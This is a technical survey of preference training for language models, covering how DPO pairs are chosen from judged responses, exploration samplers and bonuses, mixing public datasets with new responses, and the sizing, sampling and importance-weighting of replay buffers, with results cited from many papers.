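Exact ties are rare when a reward model outputs a decimal score, but common when a language model gives a whole-number grade. If a judge gave grades of 7, 8 and 9 equally often, two or more of four responses would share the top grade 56% of the time. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, describes a recipe that grades four responses per prompt from 1 to 10. When several responses share the highest grade, the recipe picks one of them at random as the chosen response. It also randomly selects up to two rejected responses from those with the lowest grade. *BEACON* (2025), which pairs the best and worst of 16 responses, drops a prompt if all its responses have the same score.

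The policy can also learn from ties. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) applies the DPO loss to each pair in both directions and weights each direction by the probability that the scores imply. For the tied answers B and F, both weights are one half, so the loss is lowest when their log-ratios are equal, which teaches the policy that neither answer is better.

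The LLM-jp recipe also drops any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to reduce length bias. This rule would discard every pair with E, including E against H.

### How many candidates, and which one to reject

The usual rule is to pair the best response to a prompt with the worst, and *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that five responses per prompt are enough for large gains. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more would help by training Llama 3 and Mistral models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the open reward model ArmoRM to score responses. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.9% with two responses per prompt to 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

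To find the cause, they generated 200 responses per prompt and picked seven from each set: the highest and lowest scores, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations either side of it. These seven points give 21 possible pairings. Training each of four models on every pairing produced 84 policies. They then repeated part of the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. In these runs, the chosen response always had the highest score:

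| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the response that scores two standard deviations below the mean, which gave the best results in most of their tests. For this model, though, rejected responses anywhere from there up to the mean work about equally well, since one-point differences on 805 prompts are within chance. Larger drops in performance occur when the rejected response is the lowest of 400 or scores almost as high as the chosen one.

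They argue that pairing the best response with the worst does poorly because the score gap keeps growing with the number of candidates, until the loss saturates and the policy overfits to outliers. The best-against-worst runs did have the lowest training loss. But the standard DPO loss contains the policy's log-ratios, not the reward model's scores, so a large score gap doesn't saturate it directly. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, like H, and the policy can lower the loss by learning to avoid a fault that was already rare.

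Xiao and colleagues also propose a rule that takes less computation, which rejects the lowest-scoring of five random responses and chooses the highest-scoring of all the candidates. With this rule, win rates generally kept rising up to 200 candidates, although Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell slightly after 100. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, and reaching 2.0 would take about 28 responses. The rule probably works because the rejected response's exact position in the distribution matters little.

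The compute needed for generation limits how many candidates a developer can sample. Going from two candidates to five added 13 points. Going from five to 400, with a well-chosen rejected response, added about four more but took 80 times as much compute to generate. Each policy in these tests had only one round of DPO, on responses from its starting model. In an online loop, a developer could instead use the extra compute to sample responses from more recent versions of the policy.

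### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss for any set of pairs, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

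When the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the reference cancels and the policy becomes $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. The policy therefore learns to write like the chosen responses, but no better than them. Changing the rejected responses has little effect if the change involves only responses that are rare among the chosen ones, because the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is already small for those responses.

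Their experiments support this. They gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected one from second-best to worst raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

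A larger score gap often comes with a better chosen response, so Pan and colleagues measured their effects separately. Improving the chosen response at a similar gap added 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only about 1. This suggests using a minimum gap to remove unreliable pairs, but not seeking the widest gap for its own sake.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response dominates the update. The loss depends on the logarithms of the two responses' probabilities, and a logarithm is steepest near zero. Once the rejected response has become unlikely, a small further drop in its probability lowers the loss more than an equal rise in the chosen one's. This is compatible with the earlier claim, because the rejected response can dominate the updates even if its exact quality has little effect on the final win rate. Pan and colleagues also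 got their best results by rejecting the worst response, but they picked it from five responses, not 400.

### Sampling from something other than the policy

Choosing the best and worst of several responses shifts the training data towards extreme scores. A developer can also change the distribution the responses come from.

One option is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model, so that each pair compares the policy's present behaviour with its starting point. In the three-response toy case, these comparisons become less useful as the policy improves. After three rounds, only 12% of these mixed pairs compare B with C, the two best responses, compared with 42% when both responses come from the current policy. Most of the other mixed pairs contain A, which the policy has already learned to avoid.

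Shi, Zhou and Du propose a sampler that moves further from the policy in both directions, favoring higher-reward responses for one side of the pair and lower-reward responses for the other. DPO corrects the policy in proportion to the error in its predicted preference probability. The logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so the same error in reward produces a weaker correction for pairs with a large gap. Sampling those pairs more often compensates for this. The true rewards are unknown, so the sampler uses the policy's log-ratios instead.

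In the practical version, the current policy writes both responses in some pairs. In the others, the responses come from

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$$

after rescaling. One distribution exaggerates the policy's changes since the reference, while the other is halfway back to it. After three rounds of the toy case, C has a probability of 38% under the policy, 75% under the exaggerated distribution and 9% under the halfway one. The generator approximates these distributions by combining the two models' scores for each token, so it has to run both models.

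Their theory predicts a large speed-up. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$ under uniform sampling and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with their sampler. After five updates, the bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. These bounds assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, and neither assumption holds for a language model.

The gains in real training were much smaller. The "over 7.4%" improvement in the abstract is relative to DPO on responses from the reference model. Compared with on-policy DPO, the sampler added 2.4 points on one set of prompts and 0.9 on another, the latter less than the variation between training runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so we can't tell from these scores whether people would prefer the responses.

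### Exploration bonuses

Another approach is to change the loss so that the policy tries unfamiliar responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that ordinary online DPO can fail without such a change. In their example with only two responses, the reference model almost never writes the better one. Online DPO may then need at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one pair per round, to get close to the best policy. This is about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$ but only six for $\beta = 0.05$, so the problem is serious only when the KL penalty $\beta$ is very weak.

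Their method, XPO, pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model, and adds this term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ are the reference model's responses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the term makes these responses less likely and moves probability to others. The DPO part of the loss limits this shift because it still trains the model to fit the comparisons collected so far. Moving probability to unseen responses is a weakness of offline DPO, but it is useful here because the preference model soon evaluates them.

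*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar term in a method called SELM. In the paper's tests, a very small $\alpha$ made almost no difference, while a large one made the method less effective. For each prompt, a small preference model ranks one new response together with the chosen and rejected responses from an existing dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the pair.

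The table compares each change with plain online or iterative DPO after three rounds. The first four rows give win rates over the reference model, and the rest give benchmark scores in percent.

| Change | Test | Plain DPO | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paired with reference | Safe-RLHF prompts | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Policy paired with reference | Iterative-Prompt | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| Shi, Zhou and Du's sampler | Safe-RLHF prompts | 78.3 | 80.7 |
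| Shi, Zhou and Du's sampler | Iterative-Prompt | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| XPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| XPO | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| SELM, Zephyr | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| SELM, Llama 3 Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.2 | 34.7 |

No gain exceeds 2.4 points, and Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can shift their chat scores by 3 to 4 points. Evaluation settings also affect scores. Xie and colleagues measured 23.1% on Arena-Hard for the final model from Dong and colleagues, who had reported 29.1%. Most of the differences are in the same direction, so the methods may well help a little, but a developer would need several runs to confirm it.

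Generating more candidates is a simpler way to explore. The model from Dong and colleagues started from the same checkpoint as XPO and used the same prompts, but it formed each preference pair from the best and worst of eight responses, four times as many as XPO needs. In Xie and colleagues' evaluation, it scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard.

### Adding pairs from an existing dataset

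Developers who generate new responses often also have a public preference dataset. Unlike a replay buffer, it can contain answers that the policy would never generate.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested the simplest combination, with half the data from each source. The starting model wrote the new responses once, before training, so the experiment compares sources and doesn't test the effect of refreshing. A reward model labelled both kinds of pair, and every run used the same number of pairs. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

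| Starting model and dataset | Dataset pairs | New pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture did best in every row. The abstract gives an average improvement of 6.03 points, which matches only the Tülu rows. The average for Llama is 3.0. This smaller gain fits Sun, Li and colleagues' account of training stages, because Llama had already been through preference training and Tülu had not.

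The mixture also beat two more complicated methods in every row, HyPO from Song and colleagues and the sampler from Shi, Zhou and Du. That sampler still beat the plain new pairs by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Some of this gain may come from fresher responses, since the sampler uses the current policy.

New pairs and dataset pairs seem to help with different tasks. For Llama, new pairs gave win rates 5.7 points higher than dataset pairs on mathematics prompts and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on recommendations. A language model judged the answers, so the mathematics figure doesn't measure how many were correct. Each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

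Variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of mixing. Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or asking for different answers. The win rate fell from 26.9% at a temperature of 1 to 26.2% at a temperature of 3, and to 21.4% when they asked for different answers. These responses also got much lower reward scores than the mixture. UltraFeedback adds variety without the same loss of quality because it contains answers from GPT-4 and other strong models. Mixing the best-scoring 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of new data improved the result further. When they trained only on selected UltraFeedback pairs, selecting by total score generally worked better than selecting by score gap, dissimilarity or likelihood under the starting model.

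The best proportion of on-policy data is less certain. An equal mixture did best in Li and Khashabi's tests. Pan and colleagues tried smaller shares, using the model's own responses as the rejected ones. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality chosen responses, the gains were only about two points. They didn't test larger shares, so their results don't conflict with Li and Khashabi's.

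A developer can also build each pair from both sources, taking the chosen response from the dataset and the rejected one from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that when $\beta$ is small, this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting. In their UltraFeedback test, this method scored 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8%. Refreshing only the rejected responses therefore adds little if the chosen ones never change.

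MetaAPO, which chooses between the two sources prompt by prompt, processes the offline dataset in parts during a single pass, as *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* describes:

1. Compute a preference score for each offline pair under the current policy.
2. Feed the score to a small two-layer network, which returns a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Use the weights to guide which prompts get new responses.
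4. Train on the old and new pairs together, with the weights setting how much each counts in the loss.
5. Periodically retrain the network to estimate the benefit of new responses more accurately.

The paper reports 42% lower costs for online annotation. This saving matters most when a person or an expensive AI judge labels the new responses. A developer with a cheap reward model can first try an equal mixture of older and new data, which needs no extra network.

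## Setting the size, age and sampling rule of a replay buffer

A replay buffer changes at every training step as new responses enter and old ones leave, whereas a public dataset stays fixed. The buffer therefore holds responses that the policy generated at different times. The developer decides how long responses stay, how often training reuses them and which ones it samples.

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from reasoning tasks. The replay experiments below all used verifiable rewards, so their results may not hold for a learned reward model, whose errors a buffer would store and repeat.

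### What an entry contains

A useful entry holds:

- the prompt and the response;
- the score, and the version of the reward model that gave it, because scores from a retrained model aren't comparable with older ones;
- the log-probability of each token under the policy that generated it;
- the step at which the policy generated it;
- a label linking it to the other responses to the same prompt.

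*Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) stores nearly the same things, with one entry per group of responses. The group matters because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, and finding the best and worst responses to pair requires all the group's scores.

The generator should save each token's log-probability as it writes. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) warns that recomputing these values later may give different results, because the training and generation software can assign different probabilities to the same token.

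The main limit on a buffer's size is how old its responses can get before training on them stops helping. Storage is rarely a constraint. With four bytes for each token and four for its log-probability, 6,400 responses of 500 tokens take up about 26 megabytes.

### A worked buffer

Suppose the buffer holds 6,400 responses. Each training step has four parts:

1. Generate and score 64 new responses, and add them to the buffer.
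2. If the buffer is over its limit, delete the oldest 64.
3. Draw 256 responses at random, leaving them in the buffer.
4. Update the policy once on those 256.

Write $N$ for the size of the buffer, $R$ for the number of new responses per step and $B$ for the batch size. Once the buffer is full, the arithmetic is simple:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of an entry | $N/R$ | 100 steps |
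| Average age of a drawn response | $(N/R - 1)/2$ | 49.5 steps |
| Average uses of each response (the replay ratio) | $B/R$ | 4 |
| Share of the batch that is new | $R/N$ | 1%, or 2.6 responses |

Buffer size affects the age of the responses but not how often training uses them. With a buffer of 640, training would also use each response four times on average, but within ten steps.

The number of times each response is used varies widely around the average. About 2% of responses leave the buffer without entering a batch, and 5% enter eight or more. Responses from the start of a run can be used far more often. If training begins when the buffer holds only 64 responses, the first batch uses each of them four times, and they remain overused until the buffer fills. Training uses each of them about 21 times before they leave. Starting replay after 20 steps reduces this to about six.

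In the last row of the table, hardly any of the batch comes from the current policy, which is a more serious problem. The developer can fix this by putting all 64 new responses into the batch and drawing the other 192 from the buffer. Each response is still used four times on average, but the first use is immediate, and the average age of responses in the batch falls to about 38 steps.

A limit on size and a limit on age are equivalent only if the same number of responses enters the buffer at every step. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they give GRPO no training signal. This filter kept only 34% of groups for their smallest model and 49% for a larger one. At those rates, an entry in the worked buffer would last 294 and 204 steps respectively, instead of 100.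 Yoo and colleagues therefore delete entries by age and keep a size limit only as a backstop.

### How much reuse is worthwhile

Reusing responses saves generation, but it makes the training data older and more repetitive. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, a paper presented at ICML, turn this trade-off into an optimisation problem. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog post that works through their derivation, gives the quantity to minimise as

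$$J(x,y) = \sigma^2(x) \cdot \frac{\mu + y}{\mu} \cdot \left(\rho + \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y}\right)$$

Here $x = N/R$ is the lifetime of an entry, $y = B/R$ is the replay ratio, and $\mu$ is the compute needed to generate a response divided by the compute needed to train on it. The first factor is the noise that a typical stored response adds to the gradient, and this noise grows as the response ages. The second is the compute spent for each new response, up to a constant. The third describes how much of the noise remains after averaging over a batch. It includes $\rho$, which measures how strongly the stored responses are correlated because training on earlier responses shaped the policy that generated later ones.

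Multiplying out the last two factors leaves two terms that depend on $y$. One is $1/y$, which falls as reuse increases, and the other is $y(\rho + 1/x)/\mu$, which rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + 1/x}}$$

The best replay ratio therefore grows with the square root of the compute needed for generation. If generation takes four times as much compute, the best ratio doubles.

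For the buffer in the worked example, $x$ is 100. If generation took 80% of the compute without replay, $\mu$ would be 4. The best replay ratio would then be 20 with no correlation ($\rho = 0$), 4 with $\rho = 0.24$, and 2 with $\rho = 1$. Since a developer won't know $\rho$ in advance, the formula is better for predicting the direction of a change than for choosing the first setting.

If the noise grows faster as responses age, the best buffer is much smaller, but the best replay ratio is only slightly lower. With $\mu = 4$ and $\rho = 0.24$, if the noise $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $x^{0.05}$, the best lifetime is about 38 steps, with a replay ratio of 3.9. At that rate, the noise rises by 26% when the lifetime goes from 1 step to 100. If the noise grows in proportion to $x^{0.2}$, the best lifetime is only seven or eight steps, with a replay ratio of 3.3.

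The formula applies in the limit of a very small learning rate, where old responses add only noise. At ordinary learning rates they also add systematic error, which the proof limits by requiring the learning rate to fall in proportion to $1/x$. Song, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they lengthened the refresh interval in asynchronous GRPO, so a larger buffer probably requires a new learning-rate search too.

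### What the buffer saved

Arnal and colleagues tested a simple buffer on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using MATH problems and verifiable rewards. The generator kept adding responses to the buffer, the trainer sampled from them uniformly, and the oldest responses were removed first. *RL Experience Replay* describes one comparison between a setup without replay, which used six processors for generation and two for training, and a setup with replay, which used five for generation and three for training.

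The compute for each update is proportional to $1 + W/T$, where $W$ and $T$ are the numbers of generating and training workers. It fell by a third, from 4 units to 2.67. An update on older responses may improve the policy less, so the runs should be compared by accuracy at the same total compute. On that measure, the run with replay matched or beat the one without. Replay cut the compute for generation by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy.

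The buffer also delayed the collapse that often follows peak accuracy in this kind of training. It improved pass@k, the share of problems the policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts, more than it improved single-attempt accuracy. This suggests that the older responses helped the policy keep several ways of solving a problem. The same effect might preserve different styles of answer in preference training, but these experiments can't show that.

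Reusing responses doesn't always help. When Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the policy learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Those responses were only one step old, so staleness alone is an unlikely explanation. Their system, *ReFlow*, instead varies the amount of replay. When generation falls behind, the trainer fills the batch from the buffer, up to a maximum share, and excludes responses beyond an age limit.

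It also gives replayed responses less weight in the loss. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the batch is replayed and each replayed response has weight $\tau$, replay contributes this share of the update:

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau\lambda}{1-\lambda+\tau\lambda}$$

When half the batch is replayed at half weight, replayed responses supply one third of the update ($\alpha = 1/3$). In the worked buffer with all 64 new responses in the batch, three quarters of the batch is replayed, and the weight would have to fall to one sixth to give the same share. Training would then use 75% of its computation on responses that supply 33% of the update, so a developer who wants such a low share should first consider a lower replay ratio.

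Tian and colleagues report up to 2.06 times the training throughput of other systems, with similar or better final performance. Only part of the speedup comes from replay, because their system also moves processors between generation and training during the run.

### Choosing which responses to reuse

Uniform drawing is the simplest rule. The alternatives favour recent responses, high rewards or high advantages.

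*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and replaces them with the newest useful groups from the buffer. If at least half of each batch is useful, every replacement is one step old. If only 34% is useful, as Yoo and colleagues measured for their smallest model, the replacements are one or two steps old. The buffer therefore needs to hold only one batch.

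Mao and colleagues justify the rule by proving that the distance between two policies is at most $\epsilon n/2$, where $n$ is the number of updates between them and $\epsilon$ is the largest relative change in any token's probability per update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, after ten updates. The bound supports preferring newer responses but doesn't determine a maximum age. Their method performed about as well as a leading alternative that generates extra responses until the batch is full, and it required far less generation.

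In *RePO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep earlier responses to each prompt and reuse them in training when the prompt comes up again. They tried reusing all of the responses, the most recent, the highest-scoring, or the group with the most varied scores, and found that the best rule depended on the model and task. In their main comparison, they reused recent responses for base models and high-scoring ones for instruction-tuned models.

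Replay raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 43.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 17.4% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second gain is large mostly because the baseline failed, since the model trained with GRPO without replay solved only 9.8% of easy school problems. With Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the loss, the same model scored 30.9% without replay and 32.2% with it. Qwen3-1.7B still gained about four points from replay under Dr. GRPO.

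The way Li and colleagues computed advantages affected accuracy more than replay itself did. Comparing old responses only with old ones, and new with new, gave Qwen3-1.7B an accuracy of 43.6%. Combining them in one group gave 27.2%, far below training without replay. A developer who adds a replay buffer to GRPO should therefore compute separate means for old and new responses.

In a related approach, *RLEP* (2025) trains a policy until it stops improving, then restarts training from the beginning and mixes the first policy's successful answers with new ones. Any rule that favors high-reward responses is riskier with a learned reward model, because the buffer would keep returning responses like E in the wine-stain example, whose score is high partly by mistake.

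A buffer can favor responses with large advantages, positive or negative. The advantage measures how unusual a response's reward was in its group. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four are correct, every advantage is 1 or −1. Yoo and colleagues draw each response with a probability proportional to the square root of its advantage's size, so the single correct answer is drawn 1.6 times as often as a response from the evenly split group. Rare failures on easy prompts are favored in the same way.

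They trained Qwen3 models at three sizes on mathematics problems and compared this rule with two others, one that drew groups uniformly and one that favoured groups with more varied rewards. Every buffer had an age limit of ten steps, and the replay ratio was 1.5. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Parameters | No replay | Uniform | Varied rewards | High advantage |
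|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.2 | 11.4 ± 0.4 | 11.8 ± 0.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 ± 0.1 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 0.2 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 ± 1.0 | 26.9 ± 1.7 | 26.0 ± 0.9 | 29.4 ± 2.3 |

Uniform replay made no clear difference at any model size, since even the drop at 4 billion parameters is within the variation between runs. The last column also has an advantage unrelated to its sampling rule, because its batches kept every new response, while the other two drew from a pool of old and new responses. With a ten-step limit, only about 9% of that pool is new.

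Single runs separate the effect of keeping new responses in each batch from the effect of the rule for choosing old ones. When every batch of the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its new responses, accuracy was 15.8% without replay, 16.2% when individual old responses were drawn uniformly and 16.6% with the high-advantage rule. These differences are small, but pass@k rose more, from 27.6% without replay to 29.0% with uniform drawing and 32.4% with the high-advantage rule. At 4 billion parameters, drawing high-advantage responses from the mixed pool lowered accuracy from 26.7% to 23.5%. Keeping the new responses in the batch therefore seems at least as important as the rule for choosing old ones.

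Old data hurt accuracy in one of these tests. At 1.7 billion parameters, raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 reduced accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, below the run without replay. A limit of one step gave 16.5%, so most of the benefit didn't require a large buffer. Each figure comes from one run.

Yoo and colleagues trained on old responses in addition to the usual new ones, whereas Arnal and colleagues used replay to reduce generation. With the added responses, 200 steps took 1.29 times as much training compute at 4 billion parameters. At equal training compute the gain was 0.75 points, and a single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain. Adding old responses in this way makes sense when generation is the bottleneck and the training processors have spare capacity.

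A buffer can also store prompts for the policy to answer again. Wan and colleagues reuse good responses from the last three steps only, but return to prompts that the policy had failed on and let the current policy retry them. They train on the new answers if the policy has improved. This avoids stale responses on the hardest prompts but requires more generation.

### Correcting for age with weights

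Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO need averages over the current policy's own responses. An importance weight corrects for responses from elsewhere:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the response. If the current policy is twice as likely as $\mu$ to write a response, that response counts double. The weighted average has the correct expected value as long as $\mu$ could have written every response the current policy can write.

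The cost is noise. If a few responses have very large weights, the average depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted responses would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 3.0 have an effective sample size of $16/9.38$, or 1.7, so the batch has less information than two equally weighted responses.

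The toy case with responses A, B and C shows how quickly this happens. After three rounds the policy writes C 38% of the time, while the starting policy wrote it 1% of the time, so a C from the start has a weight of 38. For a batch of 256 responses, the effective sizes are roughly:

| Policy that wrote the responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Current | 256 |
| One round earlier | 182 |
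| Two rounds earlier | 69 |
| Three rounds earlier | 16 |
| Equal shares of all four | 47 |

The last batch includes 64 responses from the current policy, which alone would have an effective size of 64. Adding 192 older responses with full weights makes the estimate less precise.

Capping the weights solves much of this problem but introduces a systematic error. With a cap of 5, the effective size of the mixed batch rises from 47 to 144, while C's share of the total weight falls from 38% to 30%. The policy would learn about C a little too slowly, but from a much steadier gradient. Parthasarathy's Stanford student project, *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?*, found that the best cap depends on the replay ratio and the age limit, and that heavier replay needs a lower cap.

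Longer responses tend to have more extreme weights, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the response has a weight of about 145. PPO and GRPO usually avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. This reduces the noise but ignores changes in the probability of the tokens that came before it.

The policy can therefore change a lot even when the token ratios are small. In Yoo and colleagues' run with a 60-step age limit, the loss clipped under 1% of the ratios for replayed tokens, yet accuracy fell, so a low clipping rate is not enough evidence that a buffer is fresh. The stored advantages may also have contributed to the drop, since they compared each response with what the policy could do up to 60 steps earlier.

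### What clipping limits

Unlike a cap on the importance weights, PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability once the ratio rises above a limit such as 1.2, or to lower a bad token's probability once the ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8. The ratio compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under an earlier one, and with replay the developer has to choose which earlier policy to use.

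Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it and has one of 0.30 now, and its response has a positive advantage. Mao and colleagues describe three treatments:

- *Ignore the age.* The loss compares the policy only with its version at the start of the current update, so the ratio is 1 and the token counts once. This leaves the bias uncorrected.
- *Compare with the generating policy.* The ratio is 1.5, which is above 1.2, so clipping removes the token from the update. The restriction holds the policy close to an older and usually worse version of itself.
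- *Separate the two jobs.* The token gets a weight of 1.5 for its age, and clipping compares the policy only with its version at the start of the update. The token contributes, and the limit on each new step is the same for old and new responses.

Mao and colleagues use the third treatment, but it can't fully correct for a priority rule, because responses drawn from a buffer that favours some over others no longer follow the distribution of the policy that generated them. Yoo and colleagues deliberately don't correct this mismatch, because doing so would cancel the extra emphasis on rare successes.

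Dropping the weights can make training unstable. A small weight normally reduces the influence of a bad response that the policy has already learned to avoid. *ASymPO* (2026) shows that without the weight, such responses can dominate the loss because their log-probabilities are very low. The policy then keeps lowering their probability and learns too little from the good responses.

A different loss can avoid this. Arnal and colleagues found that learning at high replay ratios was steadier with a loss that has no importance weights than with GRPO. They also suggest reserving part of the buffer for correct answers, because old incorrect answers do the most harm. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, by Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, also uses a loss designed for off-policy responses.

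Much older responses can be usable with a suitable correction. Zheng, Zhao and Chen used their method M2PO to train only on responses at least 256 updates old and matched on-policy accuracy on mathematics, while standard GRPO got worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier kept training stable with responses 128 updates old by controlling the variance of the gradient. The ten-step limit that worked for Yoo and colleagues is therefore specific to their loss and learning rate.

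### Why preference pairs need no weights

A pairwise loss such as DPO uses two given responses and the rater's preference between them, rather than an average over the policy's own responses. That preference doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses, so a developer can draw an old pair and compute its DPO loss exactly without knowing $\mu$.

The source of the pairs still determines which comparisons the policy is trained on. After three rounds of the toy case, 42% of pairs from the current policy compare B with C, and 7% compare A with B. In a buffer with equal shares from all four policies, 17% compare B with C, and 30% compare A with B. The buffer therefore trains the policy more on the difference between A and B, which it has mostly learned, and less on the difference between B and C, which would improve it now.

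Importance weights could in theory make the buffered pairs match the current policy's distribution, but each pair's weight would be the product of its two responses' weights. If the starting policy had written a batch of 128 pairs, the weighted batch would have an effective sample size of about one pair. Choosing the best and worst responses from a group complicates the weighting further, because a pair's chance of entering the buffer then depends on the whole group.

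For pairs, the developer has to rely mostly on the age limit and the share of new responses to control the effect of old data, which GRPO controls with weights. DPO gives less gradient weight to old pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, but a pair it still ranks wrongly keeps its full effect even if the policy no longer writes either response. This is a good reason to store the log-probabilities from generation, even though the loss doesn't need them. The developer can then drop a pair before it reaches the age limit if both responses have become far less likely since the policy wrote them.

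## What replay has done when the reward is learned from preferences

Arnal and colleagues could show what replay saves on mathematics because they compared similar setups with and without a buffer. Few studies of preference training have used a replay buffer, and most of those also changed something else, such as the loss or the generator. To isolate the effect of replay, a study needs runs that differ only in how much they train on older responses.

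### A loss that accepts old responses

Bartoldson and colleagues built a whole training system, Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), around a shared buffer. Its loss starts from the same exact solution as DPO. For the best policy, a response's log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ equals $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, so the quantity $r(x,y)/\beta - \Delta(y)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO removes the unknown $\log Z(x)$ by subtracting one response from another. TBA estimates it by averaging over $K$ responses to the prompt, then penalises each response's distance from that average:

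$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\beta} - \Delta(y_j) - \log \hat Z(x)\right)^2, \qquad \log \hat Z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\beta} - \Delta(y_j)\right)$$

The loss is zero when the difference between two responses' log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$. This condition doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses, so old responses need no importance weights. The theory does require every possible response to have some chance of entering the data.

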